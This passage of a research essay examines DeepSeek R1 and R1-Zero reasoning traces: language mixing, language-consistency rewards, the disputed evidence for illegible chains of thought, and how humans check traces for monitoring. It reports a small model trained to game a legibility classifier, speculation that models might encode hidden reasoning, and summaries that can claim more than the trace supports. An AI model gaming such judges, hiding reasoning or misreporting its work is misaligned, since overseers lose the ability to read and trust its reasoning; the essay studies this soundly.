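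|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

GRPO makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If mixed-language answers score better, mixing should spread during training, as it did here. This would explain why training might favor mixing, which DeepSeek's bilingual explanation did not.

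The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Li and colleagues wrote that mixed-language answers consistently did better, but single-language answers did better at step 1,200. All the percentages fit a sample of 64 answers at each step. If that was the sample size, only nine answers at step 1,200 were in one language, and the reversal could easily be due to chance. Only 16 answers at step 0 would have been mixed, so part of the earlier lead could be due to chance too.

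A higher score for mixed answers also doesn't prove that mixing improved accuracy. Training might have encouraged some other habit that made answers both more accurate and more likely to contain a foreign word.

The results make greedy decoding a more plausible explanation for the low counts elsewhere. A quarter of this model's answers to English questions mixed languages before the extra training, whereas two larger models distilled from R1 never switched languages on English questions under greedy decoding. GRPO needs varied answers to each question, so the Tina answers presumably came from ordinary sampling. Model size could also explain some of the difference.

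Other researchers found no general benefit from mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that Xie and colleagues found the opposite on logic puzzles, where single-language responses were more often correct. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages, then more than 80,000 from models they had fine-tuned. They adjusted for model, language and question difficulty.

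In their results, correct answers were associated with traces mainly in English, foreign terms that had the right meaning, and a more even balance of languages. Frequent switching had no significant effect in the first set of traces and was associated with wrong answers across the larger experiment. If R1-Zero benefited from using both Chinese and English, the benefit probably didn't come from switching between them every few words.

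### Banning one language

A more direct test is to stop a model from switching languages and see whether its score falls. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview by setting the probability of every token from the forbidden language to zero at each step.

On the Chinese version of MATH-500, banning English lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 questions. A statistical test put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 0.0017. This is the paper's strongest evidence that mixing languages can help.

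But the same ban raised the score on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues suggested that the model had seen more problems of this type in Chinese and solved them better in Chinese, but still switched to English out of habit.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* describes a similar test on three larger models distilled from R1. It restricted the trace to one script, such as Latin letters or Chinese characters, and left the final answer free. Average accuracy on the logic puzzles was as follows:

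| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script only | A different script only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 57% (Chinese) |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% (Latin) |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% (Latin) |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% (Latin) |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% (Latin) |

Keeping to the script of the question lowered scores by about one point for English and Chinese. Logic puzzles need few technical terms, so a ban on English words may matter less than in mathematics. These models had also learned from traces that DeepSeek filtered to remove mixed languages, so they may never have come to rely on switching languages as QwQ-32B-Preview did.

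Results were very different in the other three languages. In Hindi, banning Latin letters and Chinese characters almost eliminated performance, while making the model reason in Latin letters greatly improved it. The benefit there comes from using a language the model knows well, usually English, so it is weak evidence about whether mixing two such languages is better than using either alone.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used a gentler method, beginning the trace with a sentence in the desired language and letting the model continue. On general-knowledge questions, this was usually much better than an instruction at getting the model to reason in that language, but it often lowered accuracy. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fell from 21% to 4% in Swahili and from 26% to 8% in Yoruba.

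The largest model in the study, with 70 billion parameters, did much better. Compared with an instruction alone, the opening sentence raised its accuracy in nine of 15 languages, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in four. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 68% to 79% as the share of sentences in Spanish went from 9% to 78%. A large model can evidently reason in a language other than English without losing accuracy, though this one still lost some in Yoruba and Swahili.

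### Choosing when to switch

If some language switches help and others hurt, a model might do best by making only the helpful ones. Li and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small network that takes another model's internal activations as input. The probe predicted whether switching languages at a given point would help QwQ-32B-Preview reach the right answer.

To get training examples, they took points where the model had switched languages and made it finish the answer again without that switch. They also forced switches at points where both languages were likely continuations. A switch counted as helpful if only the version with the switch was right, and harmful if only the version without it was right. Across 2,670 examples from the Gaokao problems, 76% of switches made no difference to the final answer, 14% helped and 10% hurt.

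Even a small change can alter the rest of a long trace, so some of these effects may have nothing to do with language. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language might also correct some answers and make others wrong. Testing such replacements would show how much of the 14% and the 10% comes from the language switch itself.

The probe then ran alongside the model, blocking switches it predicted would be harmful and forcing those it predicted would be helpful. Compared with leaving the model alone, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on the Gaokao problems (standard deviation 2.12) over five random splits of the data. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per set.

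The paper's experiments support the claim that a model can sometimes do better with two languages than with one. This is weaker than the abstract's description of mixing as "a strategic reasoning behavior". Most switches made no difference, and a simple external network could improve on the model's own choices, so much of its mixing was probably not strategic.

### Why a ban differs from a reward

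None of these bans measures how much DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance, because a ban restricts a model's output without retraining it. QwQ-32B-Preview had learned to reason with English terms available. When the ban removed one, the model had to use its next choice, which could be an awkward Chinese phrase followed by a less familiar line of argument. Without further training, it could not learn a better alternative.

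A ban probably overstates how much performance a model loses when it is trained to stay in one language. A model trained with a reward can adapt over thousands of updates. If it often writes "Cauchy-Schwarz inequality" in a Chinese trace, training can make the Chinese name more likely and strengthen the steps that usually follow it. DeepSeek's reward also allowed a few foreign words in a correct answer, which a ban does not. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their hard restriction might itself have lowered performance. Their ban also detected mathematics by its opening bracket, so it may have blocked some letters in formulas written without one.

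However, a language reward during training could do harm that banning a language in the finished model would not reveal. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the methods a model tries, so if the reward discourages traces in which a useful method would have appeared, the model may never learn it. Only training the same model with and without the reward can measure this loss.

### What language rewards cost in training

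*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) includes such a comparison, with a reward modeled on DeepSeek's. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on grade-school word problems translated into Ukrainian. Before training, it solved 53.8% of the test problems. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised accuracy to 70.9%, but the model switched from reasoning in Ukrainian to reasoning almost always in English.

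They then tried several ways to keep the trace in Ukrainian:

| Training method | Accuracy | Ukrainian words in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Added bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding mostly English traces and sampling again | 63.8% | 88.0% |
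| Lower sampling temperature (0.8 instead of 1.0) | 65.6% | 81.2% |

The second row shows the result of using DeepSeek's formula at half its weight. This reduced the score by 8.4 points, about half of what the model had gained from training. Lowering the temperature, as DeepSeek did in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, kept nearly as much Ukrainian and reduced the score by 5.3 points.

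An 8.4-point loss is much larger than the "slight degradation" DeepSeek reported, but the two experiments measured different things. By the end of its unrestricted training, the Ukrainian model had abandoned a language it was weak in for one it was strong in, rather than mixing languages, and the reward made it return to the weak one. R1, by contrast, trained only on questions in its two strongest languages.

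Other results in the same paper suggest that the language reward lowers accuracy only slightly when a model drifts little from the target language. When the researchers trained the Llama model on Chinese problems without the reward, 94.1% of its words were still Chinese. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Korean problems with and without the reward. On a Korean general-knowledge test, the reward raised the share of Korean words from 71.6% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%. DeepSeek's own small-model test was closer to these cases, since its traces stayed mostly in the target language even without the reward.

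When the researchers added difficult problems to the Korean training set, the share of Korean words on grade-school problems fell from 94.0% to 14.5%, while accuracy on the Korean version of MATH-500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. R1 also trained on hard problems, so its language reward may have had to prevent more language switching than the runs on easy problems suggest. However, R1 was strong in both of its languages, so it had less to gain from switching out of either one.

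Other researchers have reported larger losses of accuracy, and ways to reduce them. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hwang and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ten languages with a reward for using the right one. Its Swahili answers stayed in Swahili, but accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%. *LANG* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a 3-billion-parameter model prompted to stay in the language of the question. Language consistency on one benchmark rose from 23.3% to 85.1%, while accuracy dropped by 11.3%. The paper also reports near-perfect consistency with less of a trade-off from its own training method, which adds multilingual hints to a language reward.

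### Whether the reward gets rid of mixing

*AdaMame* (2026) points out that a common score for language consistency identifies only the main language of a trace, so a trace with many foreign words can still score a perfect 1.0. The paper retested models trained with M-Thinker, the method from *Think Natively* that penalizes traces in the wrong language, and counted the traces in which a detector found more than one language.

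The original model, the smallest of those distilled from R1, mixed languages in 56.7% of its traces. The rate rose to 70.2% after one round of M-Thinker training and to 82.0% after two. The training may still have largely achieved its aim. If the original model often answered non-English questions entirely in English, those traces would not count as mixed. Switching them to the language of the question but leaving some English words would then raise the rate of mixing, even as the traces became easier for the user to read.

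The same effect could explain part of the odd result for R1-Zero and R1. A count of answers containing any foreign word gives one stray "wait" the same weight as a page of English. DeepSeek's reward depended on the share of words in the target language, and R1 did better than R1-Zero when mixing was measured by share of tokens.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, describes a stricter reward that penalizes any non-English token in the response to an English prompt, including the trace. During the stage of training based on human preferences, such a response gets a score 10 points below the lowest in its batch. A single Chinese character therefore puts a response at the bottom, however good the rest of it is. This should be very effective against stray words, but it would also penalize a model for quoting a Chinese name that an English-speaking user might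 want to see.

### A language reward without rewritten traces

DeepSeek trained R1 with both rewritten traces and a language reward, so we can't tell from R1 whether the reward alone would have been enough. Mistral's Magistral Medium is closer to a test of this, because Mistral trained it with a small language bonus but no reasoning traces to imitate.

*Magistral* reports that this was enough to make the model follow the user's language with little mixing, while "maintaining performance on reasoning tasks". The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6% during training. But the paper's ablations cover choices such as batch size and advantage scaling, not the language reward, so the claim about performance has less support than the claim about language.

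Mistral also translated AIME into six languages and had the model reason in each. The model scored 73.6% in English, 65.0% to 69.3% in the five other European languages, and 63.7% in Chinese. Mistral suggested that the language restriction might have caused the lower scores, but added that the model it started from had shown a similar gap. The 9.9-point difference between English and Chinese is about three questions.

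Magistral Medium also had an advantage over R1-Zero. Mistral started from a chat model already trained to write for users, and used a prompt that specified the language and requested a clear summary at the end. The result shows that a language reward can work without rewritten reasoning traces, but it doesn't show that the reward would have fixed the reasoning traces of a model trained directly from V3-Base.

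Lundin and colleagues tested the value of a supervised start more directly. They trained Qwen3 models to solve grade-school problems in Swahili, rewarding correct answers and similarity to a reference solution in Swahili. Some of the models first learned to imitate about 2,300 translated solutions, roughly the number of examples DeepSeek described for its cold start. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this raised accuracy by 6.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 12.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. The gain for the 32-billion-parameter model was 2.0 points, within the margin of error. The solutions were at most 512 tokens long, far shorter than R1's traces.

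## The dispute over illegible traces in 2025 and 2026

A reasoning trace can be unreadable even when it stays in one language. In October 2025, Arun Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that R1 and R1-Zero often wrote nonsense before giving a clear answer. If so, DeepSeek's attempts to make R1 readable had hardly worked. Six months later, another researcher repeated the test on R1 through a different hosting company, and the nonsense disappeared.

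### Jose's measurements

Jose tested 14 models on questions from GPQA Diamond, removing the answer choices to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. He divided the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score how hard each chunk was to read. A score of 1 meant clear text, and Jose thought text scoring above 5 started to get difficult to monitor.

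One of R1's traces, on a chemistry question about bromobenzene, illustrates the scores. It opens in ordinary English, which scored 1. A later passage, which scored 5, has the name of the composer Sibelius in the middle of a chemical term. Near the end, in a passage that scored 8, R1 writes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" and then puts a number in the answer box.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models produced some gibberish, mostly late in the trace, and then returned to normal for the answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never produced any. Jose described V3 as the base model of R1 and R1-Zero and concluded that reinforcement learning had probably caused it.

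Comparing R1-Zero with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero started from V3-Base, not from V3, so the two models also differ in fine-tuning. V3 also tends to write much shorter responses, so a fault that appears mainly late in long traces has less chance to occur.

R1-Zero's average score in Jose's paper was 4.59, against 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the models distilled from R1. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist drew attention to these figures in the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, an essay about whether models invent their own languages. The gap of 0.29 between R1-Zero and R1 is small compared with the standard deviation of R1's scores, which was 2.13. Taken at face value, it means the cold-start data, the language reward and the filters together made R1's traces barely more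 legible than R1-Zero's.

### Was the gibberish useful?

Jose tested this on QwQ. He cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, closed the reasoning section, and made the model answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36%. He got similar results with chunks of 500 characters and took this as evidence that the illegible text was useful to the model.

A commenter objected that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later. Suppose a model is adding 43, 29, 86 and 12, and scatters the word "marinade" among its steps after reaching 72. Cutting the trace at the first "marinade" would lose the rest of the sum, although the word contributed nothing. Jose agreed that something like this was happening, but said it was hard to separate useful words from useless ones. When he asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, he got only the reply that it was confused.

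Interrupting a model may also lower its score even if the reasoning it skips is useless. Caleb Biddulph, who had earlier written about useless text in traces, described a model trained to judge loan applications. Its score fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when someone prompted it to answer immediately. He thought the skipped reasoning had contributed nothing and the unfamiliar situation had confused the model. If he was right, part of QwQ's drop in score could have the same cause. Cutting fully legible traces short at similar points would have shown how much of the drop came from the interruption itself.

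The commenter who objected to the cuts proposed a better test, which was to delete only the nonsense, fine-tune the model on the cleaned traces, and measure how much its score fell. The commenter was 90% confident that none of Jose's models would lose more than 3%. Jose expected a bigger loss for models whose traces were as strange as those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model known for filling its traces with words such as "disclaim" and "illusions". Jose had wanted to run such a test but never got around to it.

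His other experiment avoided the problem of cutting. He sampled 100 traces from QwQ for each question and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. The correlation between legibility and correctness was positive on some questions and negative on others. It averaged 0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. Jose concluded that illegible reasoning was probably no more effective than legible reasoning.

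Another commenter later gave QwQ complete traces and had it answer from them. QwQ answered correctly more often from less legible traces, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for trace length. Neither result suggests that QwQ had found a better way to think than ordinary language.

### The same test through another host

Few people can run a model as large as R1 themselves. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models, and his R1 requests went to a host called Targon. nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and found its traces long but fluent, even on hard questions. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same 100 questions, three attempts at each and the same judge, but used a different host, Novita.

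| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Standard deviation | 2.135 | 0.755 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored exactly 5. The Targon column comes from nostalgebraist's count of Jose's files. Jose's paper instead gives 29.4% for scores of 7 or more, and nostalgebraist could not explain the difference. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

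The accuracy figures matter because a clearer trace could have come from a worse copy of R1. With about 300 answers on each side, the 3.9-point lead in fully correct answers could be chance, but the 11.5-point drop in wrong answers is less likely to be.

Most of that drop seems to come from the gibberish. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in a wrong answer. Without those 60, Targon's error rate is about 33%, not far from Novita's 28.8%. nostalgebraist also checked whether difficult questions could have caused both the gibberish and the errors. On questions where Targon's three traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

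nostalgebraist first let OpenRouter choose between Novita and Microsoft's Azure, the only companies still offering R1 there. Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because they ran out of room, so nostalgebraist repeated the run with Novita alone. Choosing a host after seeing some results can bias a comparison, but missing answers were a reasonable ground for the choice. DeepSeek itself no longer offered R1, so nobody could compare either host with the developer's own version.

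### How a faulty deployment produces gibberish

A company that hosts an open model downloads its parameters but runs them on its own software. It must choose a number format for the parameters, format the user's question as the model expects, split the calculation across many chips, and sample tokens at a sensible temperature. A mistake in any of these steps can distort the next-token probabilities without stopping the model from producing text.

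Small distortions add up in a long trace. Suppose a fault makes the model pick an almost random token once in every 1,000. A trace of 8,000 tokens would contain about eight of them. The model generates each new token from the text so far, including these errors, so each error makes further nonsense more likely. This would produce traces that start well and deteriorate, which is the pattern Jose found.

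nostalgebraist had seen badly configured copies of R1 lapse into what the post calls "token soup", a run of unrelated words that looks almost like random picks from the model's vocabulary. The examples in Jose's paper looked the same. In nostalgebraist's experience the soup could also appear in the answer, whereas Jose's models always returned to legible text there. That is a small point in favor of Jose's original interpretation, although an answer is short and the marker that ends the trace is a strong cue to start writing normally.

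Nobody has identified what was wrong with Targon's copy. One possible cause is quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Jose remembered that the hosts with legible traces were the ones marked as quantized, which was why he had avoided them. But his run's saved settings specified an 8-bit version from Targon, and Novita's version was also 8-bit, so 8-bit quantization alone can't explain the difference. Temperature may have contributed, since Jose noticed that lowering it reduced the gibberish.

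### Jose's reply

Jose called the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that a bad setup had contaminated his results. He wrote that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and that he should have tested how well each host's copy performed before relying on it. In hindsight, he thought some of the results would have made "a mildly interesting blogpost".

He still defended the experiments on QwQ, which he believed was less sensitive to the choice of host, though he wasn't confident. He also disputed one inference from the accuracy figures, arguing that illegible reasoning could help a model get to the right answer and still be worse than legible reasoning it might have done instead. nostalgebraist agreed, and said the claim was only that Targon's gibberish was no improvement on legible reasoning.

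The re-run removes the main evidence that R1 itself writes gibberish. It doesn't directly affect the results for QwQ, which nobody in the exchange had tested through a second host.

### What is left for R1-Zero

nostalgebraist's re-run covered only R1. No one appears to have published a repeat of the R1-Zero measurement since, and it may be difficult to arrange, because few companies ever hosted the model.

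Jose's score of 4.59 for R1-Zero is now very hard to interpret, because he may have used a faulty copy of that model too. If he did, the host could have caused much of the score, and a sound copy might score close to R1's 2.28. If his copy was sound, the correct comparison is between 4.59 and 2.28, and the gap of 2.3 points would mean that the remedies made a large difference, as DeepSeek reported.

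Bronson Schoen, a researcher who has studied o3's traces, argued in the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* that a problem with R1's hosts doesn't explain why DeepSeek found R1-Zero hard to read. DeepSeek ran R1-Zero itself and based its complaint on the outputs it got.

Schoen also wrote that DeepSeek had noted gibberish in R1-Zero. This goes further than DeepSeek did, since every defect it listed can occur without gibberish. nostalgebraist, who had also used R1-Zero, recalled its traces as much more legible than o3's. ARC Prize had also seen little incoherence.

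### How far to trust a model as judge

Even with a sound copy of R1-Zero, the result would depend on the judge. Jose said he had been told that GPT-4o gave high scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. The judge's explanations for the three Novita traces that scored 5 show how this can happen. In one, the judge cited the naming of compounds, and in another it cited SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of letters and symbols. A chemist would expect both in an answer to a chemistry question. The judge also mentioned repetition and awkward grammar, which are real faults but very different from gibberish.

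*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a post from April, describes further problems with model judges and with reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Its author, commenting on Jose's study, reported difficulty reproducing the R1 results and found that different judges gave inconsistent scores. Things other than gibberish also seemed to affect the scores, such as Chinese text that made sense in context.

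A judge that penalizes coherent Chinese would be a particular problem for R1-Zero. If the model wrote a valid argument in Chinese, a reader of both languages could follow it, but the illegibility score would rise as if the passage were nonsense. Part of the 4.59 could therefore come from language mixing rather than incoherence. Scoring translated traces alongside the originals would separate the two, because translation would make coherent Chinese legible to the judge but would not fix random words.

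A model can also learn to exploit a judge during training. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to make a small model reason illegibly by rewarding it when a classifier rated its trace as illegible. In one run, the model put a lot of illegible text before a fully legible trace. In another, it repeated its last sentence many times. The experiment was small and the model weak, as the post warns, but the results show that a high illegibility score doesn't prove that the reasoning behind an answer is hidden.

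A judge could still have detected the difference between Targon and Novita, because jumbled tokens are easy to recognize and the gap was large. The doubts matter more for a small difference, such as 4.59 against 4.30. Ratings by human readers who know the subject and both languages could settle most of these doubts, but nobody seems to have published any for R1-Zero.

### Why reinforcement learning might produce gibberish

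Jose proposed three explanations before the re-run, and they remain relevant to any model whose gibberish isn't the host's fault:

- The training was unstable and damaged the model, so the strange text is a meaningless by-product.
- Training reinforced text that happened to appear in successful traces, whether or not it contained any reasoning. Jose called this vestigial reasoning, a term he took from Biddulph.
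- The model learned to pack information into text that people can't read, because this improved its answers.

Jose thought the third explanation unlikely, since illegible traces did no better than legible ones. He favored a version of the second, in which the nonsense words carry no meaning but still prompt the model to take its next useful step. Biddulph objected that by "vestigial" he had meant text with no use at all. The truncation test is central to their disagreement. Neither version predicts that illegible traces would do better than legible ones.

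The second explanation fits GRPO, which gives every token in a successful output the same credit. Jose added that the damage might spread because training could strengthen a small share of tokens, such as those where the model turns to a new line of argument, and neglect the text around them. Research on reinforcement learning suggests that such tokens account for most of the improvement from training.

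The most direct evidence that training can reinforce gibberish comes from *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. It could increase again later when some outputs containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them, especially on software engineering tasks in which the model used tools over many steps. How the model was hosted can't explain this gibberish, because Meta saw it during its own training.

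To limit gibberish, Meta rejected any output containing a token that was both rare in general and very improbable at that point. The probability had to be below about 1 in 950,000, roughly a seventh of the chance the token would have if the model picked at random from its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The rule stopped gibberish from increasing and worked better than rules based on probability and position alone.

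A rule like this could catch incoherent strings of tokens but not a trace that lacks headings or skips steps. It might also miss a fluent switch into Chinese, since a bilingual model can assign common Chinese words a high probability. DeepSeek's language reward would catch the Chinese but not a string of random English words.

Some of DeepSeek's settings gave less protection than Meta's. Meta's limit on each update took effect once a successful token became 1.25 times as likely, compared with 11 times in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's formula also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to rare successes. Meta removed this step. With one success among eight outputs of equal length, and rewards of 1 and −1, the successful output has an advantage of 1.75 under Meta's formula and 2.65 under DeepSeek's. If that output contained nonsense,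 DeepSeek's formula would reinforce the nonsense more strongly. It is not known whether this happened in R1-Zero.

Sampling temperature during training also matters. When researchers gave small models distilled from R1 further reinforcement learning, the models produced many nonsense words at a temperature of 1.5, but few or none at lower temperatures in most runs. The models still reasoned coherently between the nonsense words, which they seemed to have learned to ignore. This fits DeepSeek's decision to lower the temperature in R1's last round of training.

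### Shorthand copied from people

*the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* offers a different explanation for traces that are hard to read but not gibberish. It examines DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model that DeepSeek trained with a length penalty and a language reward. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces started in fairly complete sentences and became clipped, with missing verbs and sometimes a few words of Chinese.

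The model's abbreviations don't save tokens, though they look like a compact code it invented. It shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The essay concludes that the model was imitating people's quick notes, of which its training text contains many examples.

In one trace, the model wrote a Chinese phrase meaning "also don't know" with a wrong final character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from text that people typed hastily.

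If R1-Zero's language mixing had the same source, its base model would have learned it from the notes of people who think in both Chinese and English, which would make DeepSeek's bilingual explanation more specific. It could also help explain why enforcing one language might lower scores a little, as the essay's author pointed out in the comments. A reward for using one language would discourage useful reasoning written in a mix of languages, even if the model had not invented the mixing itself. But the evidence is a handful of examples from a different model, and imitation of human notes can't easily explain token soup or o3 writing "disclaim disclaim".

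### Whether unreadable traces are the default

Schoen and nostalgebraist disagreed about what happens when a developer takes no steps to keep traces readable. Schoen expected the meanings of words to drift, because training on outcomes alone does nothing to keep a model writing as people do. He cited R1-Zero as evidence and suspected that the developers of more readable models had trained on those models' traces in some way.

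nostalgebraist thought that outcomes put little pressure on style in either direction, so the result would depend on the starting model and the details of training. o3 was then an unusual case, and most other reasoning models wrote something much closer to ordinary English. nostalgebraist also complained that Schoen's position was hard to test. He could count an illegible trace as support, and attribute a legible one to countermeasures that the developer hadn't disclosed.

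R1-Zero is useful evidence in this dispute because DeepSeek disclosed its rewards, and none of them favored readable prose. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a second case of reinforcement learning without a fine-tuning stage, on a model with a trillion parameters. According to the paper, the model began to divide its reasoning into numbered steps without explicit formatting constraints. A language model compared its traces on 90 AIME problems with those of four strong models, including GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, for coherence and clear causal links. The paper describes the *Ring-Zero* traces as highly readable.

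That result is evidence against the idea that skipping fine-tuning necessarily makes traces unreadable. *Ring-Zero* overstates this when it says the comparison confirms that human readers find the reasoning easier to follow, since the judge was a model. The paper also came a year and a half after R1-Zero. By then the web contained many more reasoning traces written by other models, so the *Ring-Zero* base model may have written more readable reasoning from the start than V3-Base did.

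## What a human checker can do with the repaired traces

A reader who knows some calculus can check every line of the n = 12 trace that Guo and colleagues printed as a training example. The final answer is right, but the argument for it has a gap.

### Checking one trace

The problem takes n positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 17, and defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

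Only one n makes Sₙ a whole number, and the task is to find it.

The model starts by representing each square root as the longest side of a right-angled triangle that is aₖ wide and 2k − 1 high. Placed end to end, these sides form a path that finishes 17 units across and n² units up, because the first n odd numbers add up to n².

At this point the model is one step from a proof. The shortest path between two points is a straight line, which here has length √(17² + n⁴). The path can match that length if all its segments have the same slope, which means choosing each aₖ in proportion to the height of its segment. So Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289).

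The model does consider a straight line, but then objects that it can't change the number of segments or their heights. The objection is mistaken, since segments of fixed height can still line up if their widths are right, and the widths are free to vary. The model never comes back to the idea. It turns instead to Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for finding where a quantity might be largest or smallest under a constraint. This gives

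aₖ / √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) = λ

with the same λ for every k. The left side depends only on the ratio of aₖ to 2k − 1, so that ratio must be the same for every triangle. As the widths add up to 17, aₖ = 17(2k − 1)/n². Substituting these values into the sum gives √(n⁴ + 289) again.

The model's reasoning has a gap because it doesn't show which kind of stationary point it has found. The equation holds at any stationary point, where tiny changes to the widths have almost no effect on the sum, and such a point can be a minimum, a maximum or neither.

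The stationary point given by the model's formula is a minimum. For a triangle of height b and width a, the second derivative of √(b² + a²) with respect to a is b²/(b² + a²)^(3/2), which is always positive. Each term is therefore convex (its graph curves upwards), and so is the sum. A stationary point of a convex function under a constraint like this one is its minimum. For n = 2, the formula gives widths of 4.25 and 12.75 and a sum of about 17.46, while two equal widths of 8.5 give about 17.57.

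The model's review of its own steps doesn't cover whether the point is a minimum.

The rest of the trace looks for a whole number m with m² = n⁴ + 289. Rearranging and factoring gives

(m − n²)(m + n²) = 289

Since 289 is 17², the factors can only be 1 and 289 or 17 and 17. The second pair would make n zero, which the problem rules out. The first gives m = 145 and n² = 144, so n = 12.

That also proves that no other n works. Yet the model then reconsiders whether 12 is the only solution and concludes that it must be, since the question specifies only one. It didn't need to rely on the question, because its proof had already shown this.

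DeepSeek's automatic check would miss both weaknesses because it compares only the final answer with the reference. A person can find them because the trace is readable. If the model had switched to Chinese when it abandoned the straight line, a reader who knew only English could still have confirmed the last few lines of algebra, but would have had trouble seeing what went wrong before them.

This is a favorable example, because DeepSeek chose it for publication from traces it had already filtered.

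### Why the summary needs checking too

The summary below the trace is easier to read than the trace but harder to check. It describes the triangles, mentions the use of Lagrange multipliers in one sentence, and gives the resulting widths without the equation they came from. It also gives 1 and 289 as the valid pair of factors without explaining why 17 and 17 is not valid, although the trace explains this.

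DeepSeek's rule for the cold-start data allowed no new steps, so a summary that follows it will repeat any gap in the trace. Here, adding the missing argument about convexity would have broken the rule. A doubt marked by a "hmm" in the trace could also easily be lost in the summary's more formal style, which would make the summary sound more certain than the reasoning behind it.

When R1 writes its own summaries, no program ensures that they match the trace. The helpfulness reward also scored only the summary, so it favored more helpful summaries whether or not the trace supported them. A careful checker therefore has to find each of the summary's claims in the trace and make sure the model didn't later withdraw it.

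### Long traces and tired readers

This comparison takes time. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's training set average 6,094 tokens, and the n = 12 example appears to be less than half that length. In ordinary prose, 6,094 tokens would be about 4,500 words, which would take nearly 20 minutes to read, even without checking the algebra. The reader also has to remember which lines of argument the model has abandoned.

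The user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* give some idea of the burden on a human checker. They involved 100 people recruited online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person saw five questions about the timing of events in someone's life, each with the relevant facts, a model's answer and its reasoning. They rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 and also rated how demanding and frustrating the task was.

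| Rating | R1's trace | Summary of the trace | Explanation written afterwards | Trace built by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Most of the differences between R1's traces and the others were statistically significant, though the difference in mental demand between traces and summaries narrowly missed the threshold. The researchers had asked for summaries of fewer than 100 words, so participants may have preferred them largely because they were short. The participants were also lay readers with easy questions, and a mathematician checking a hard proof might well find a 100-word summary useless.

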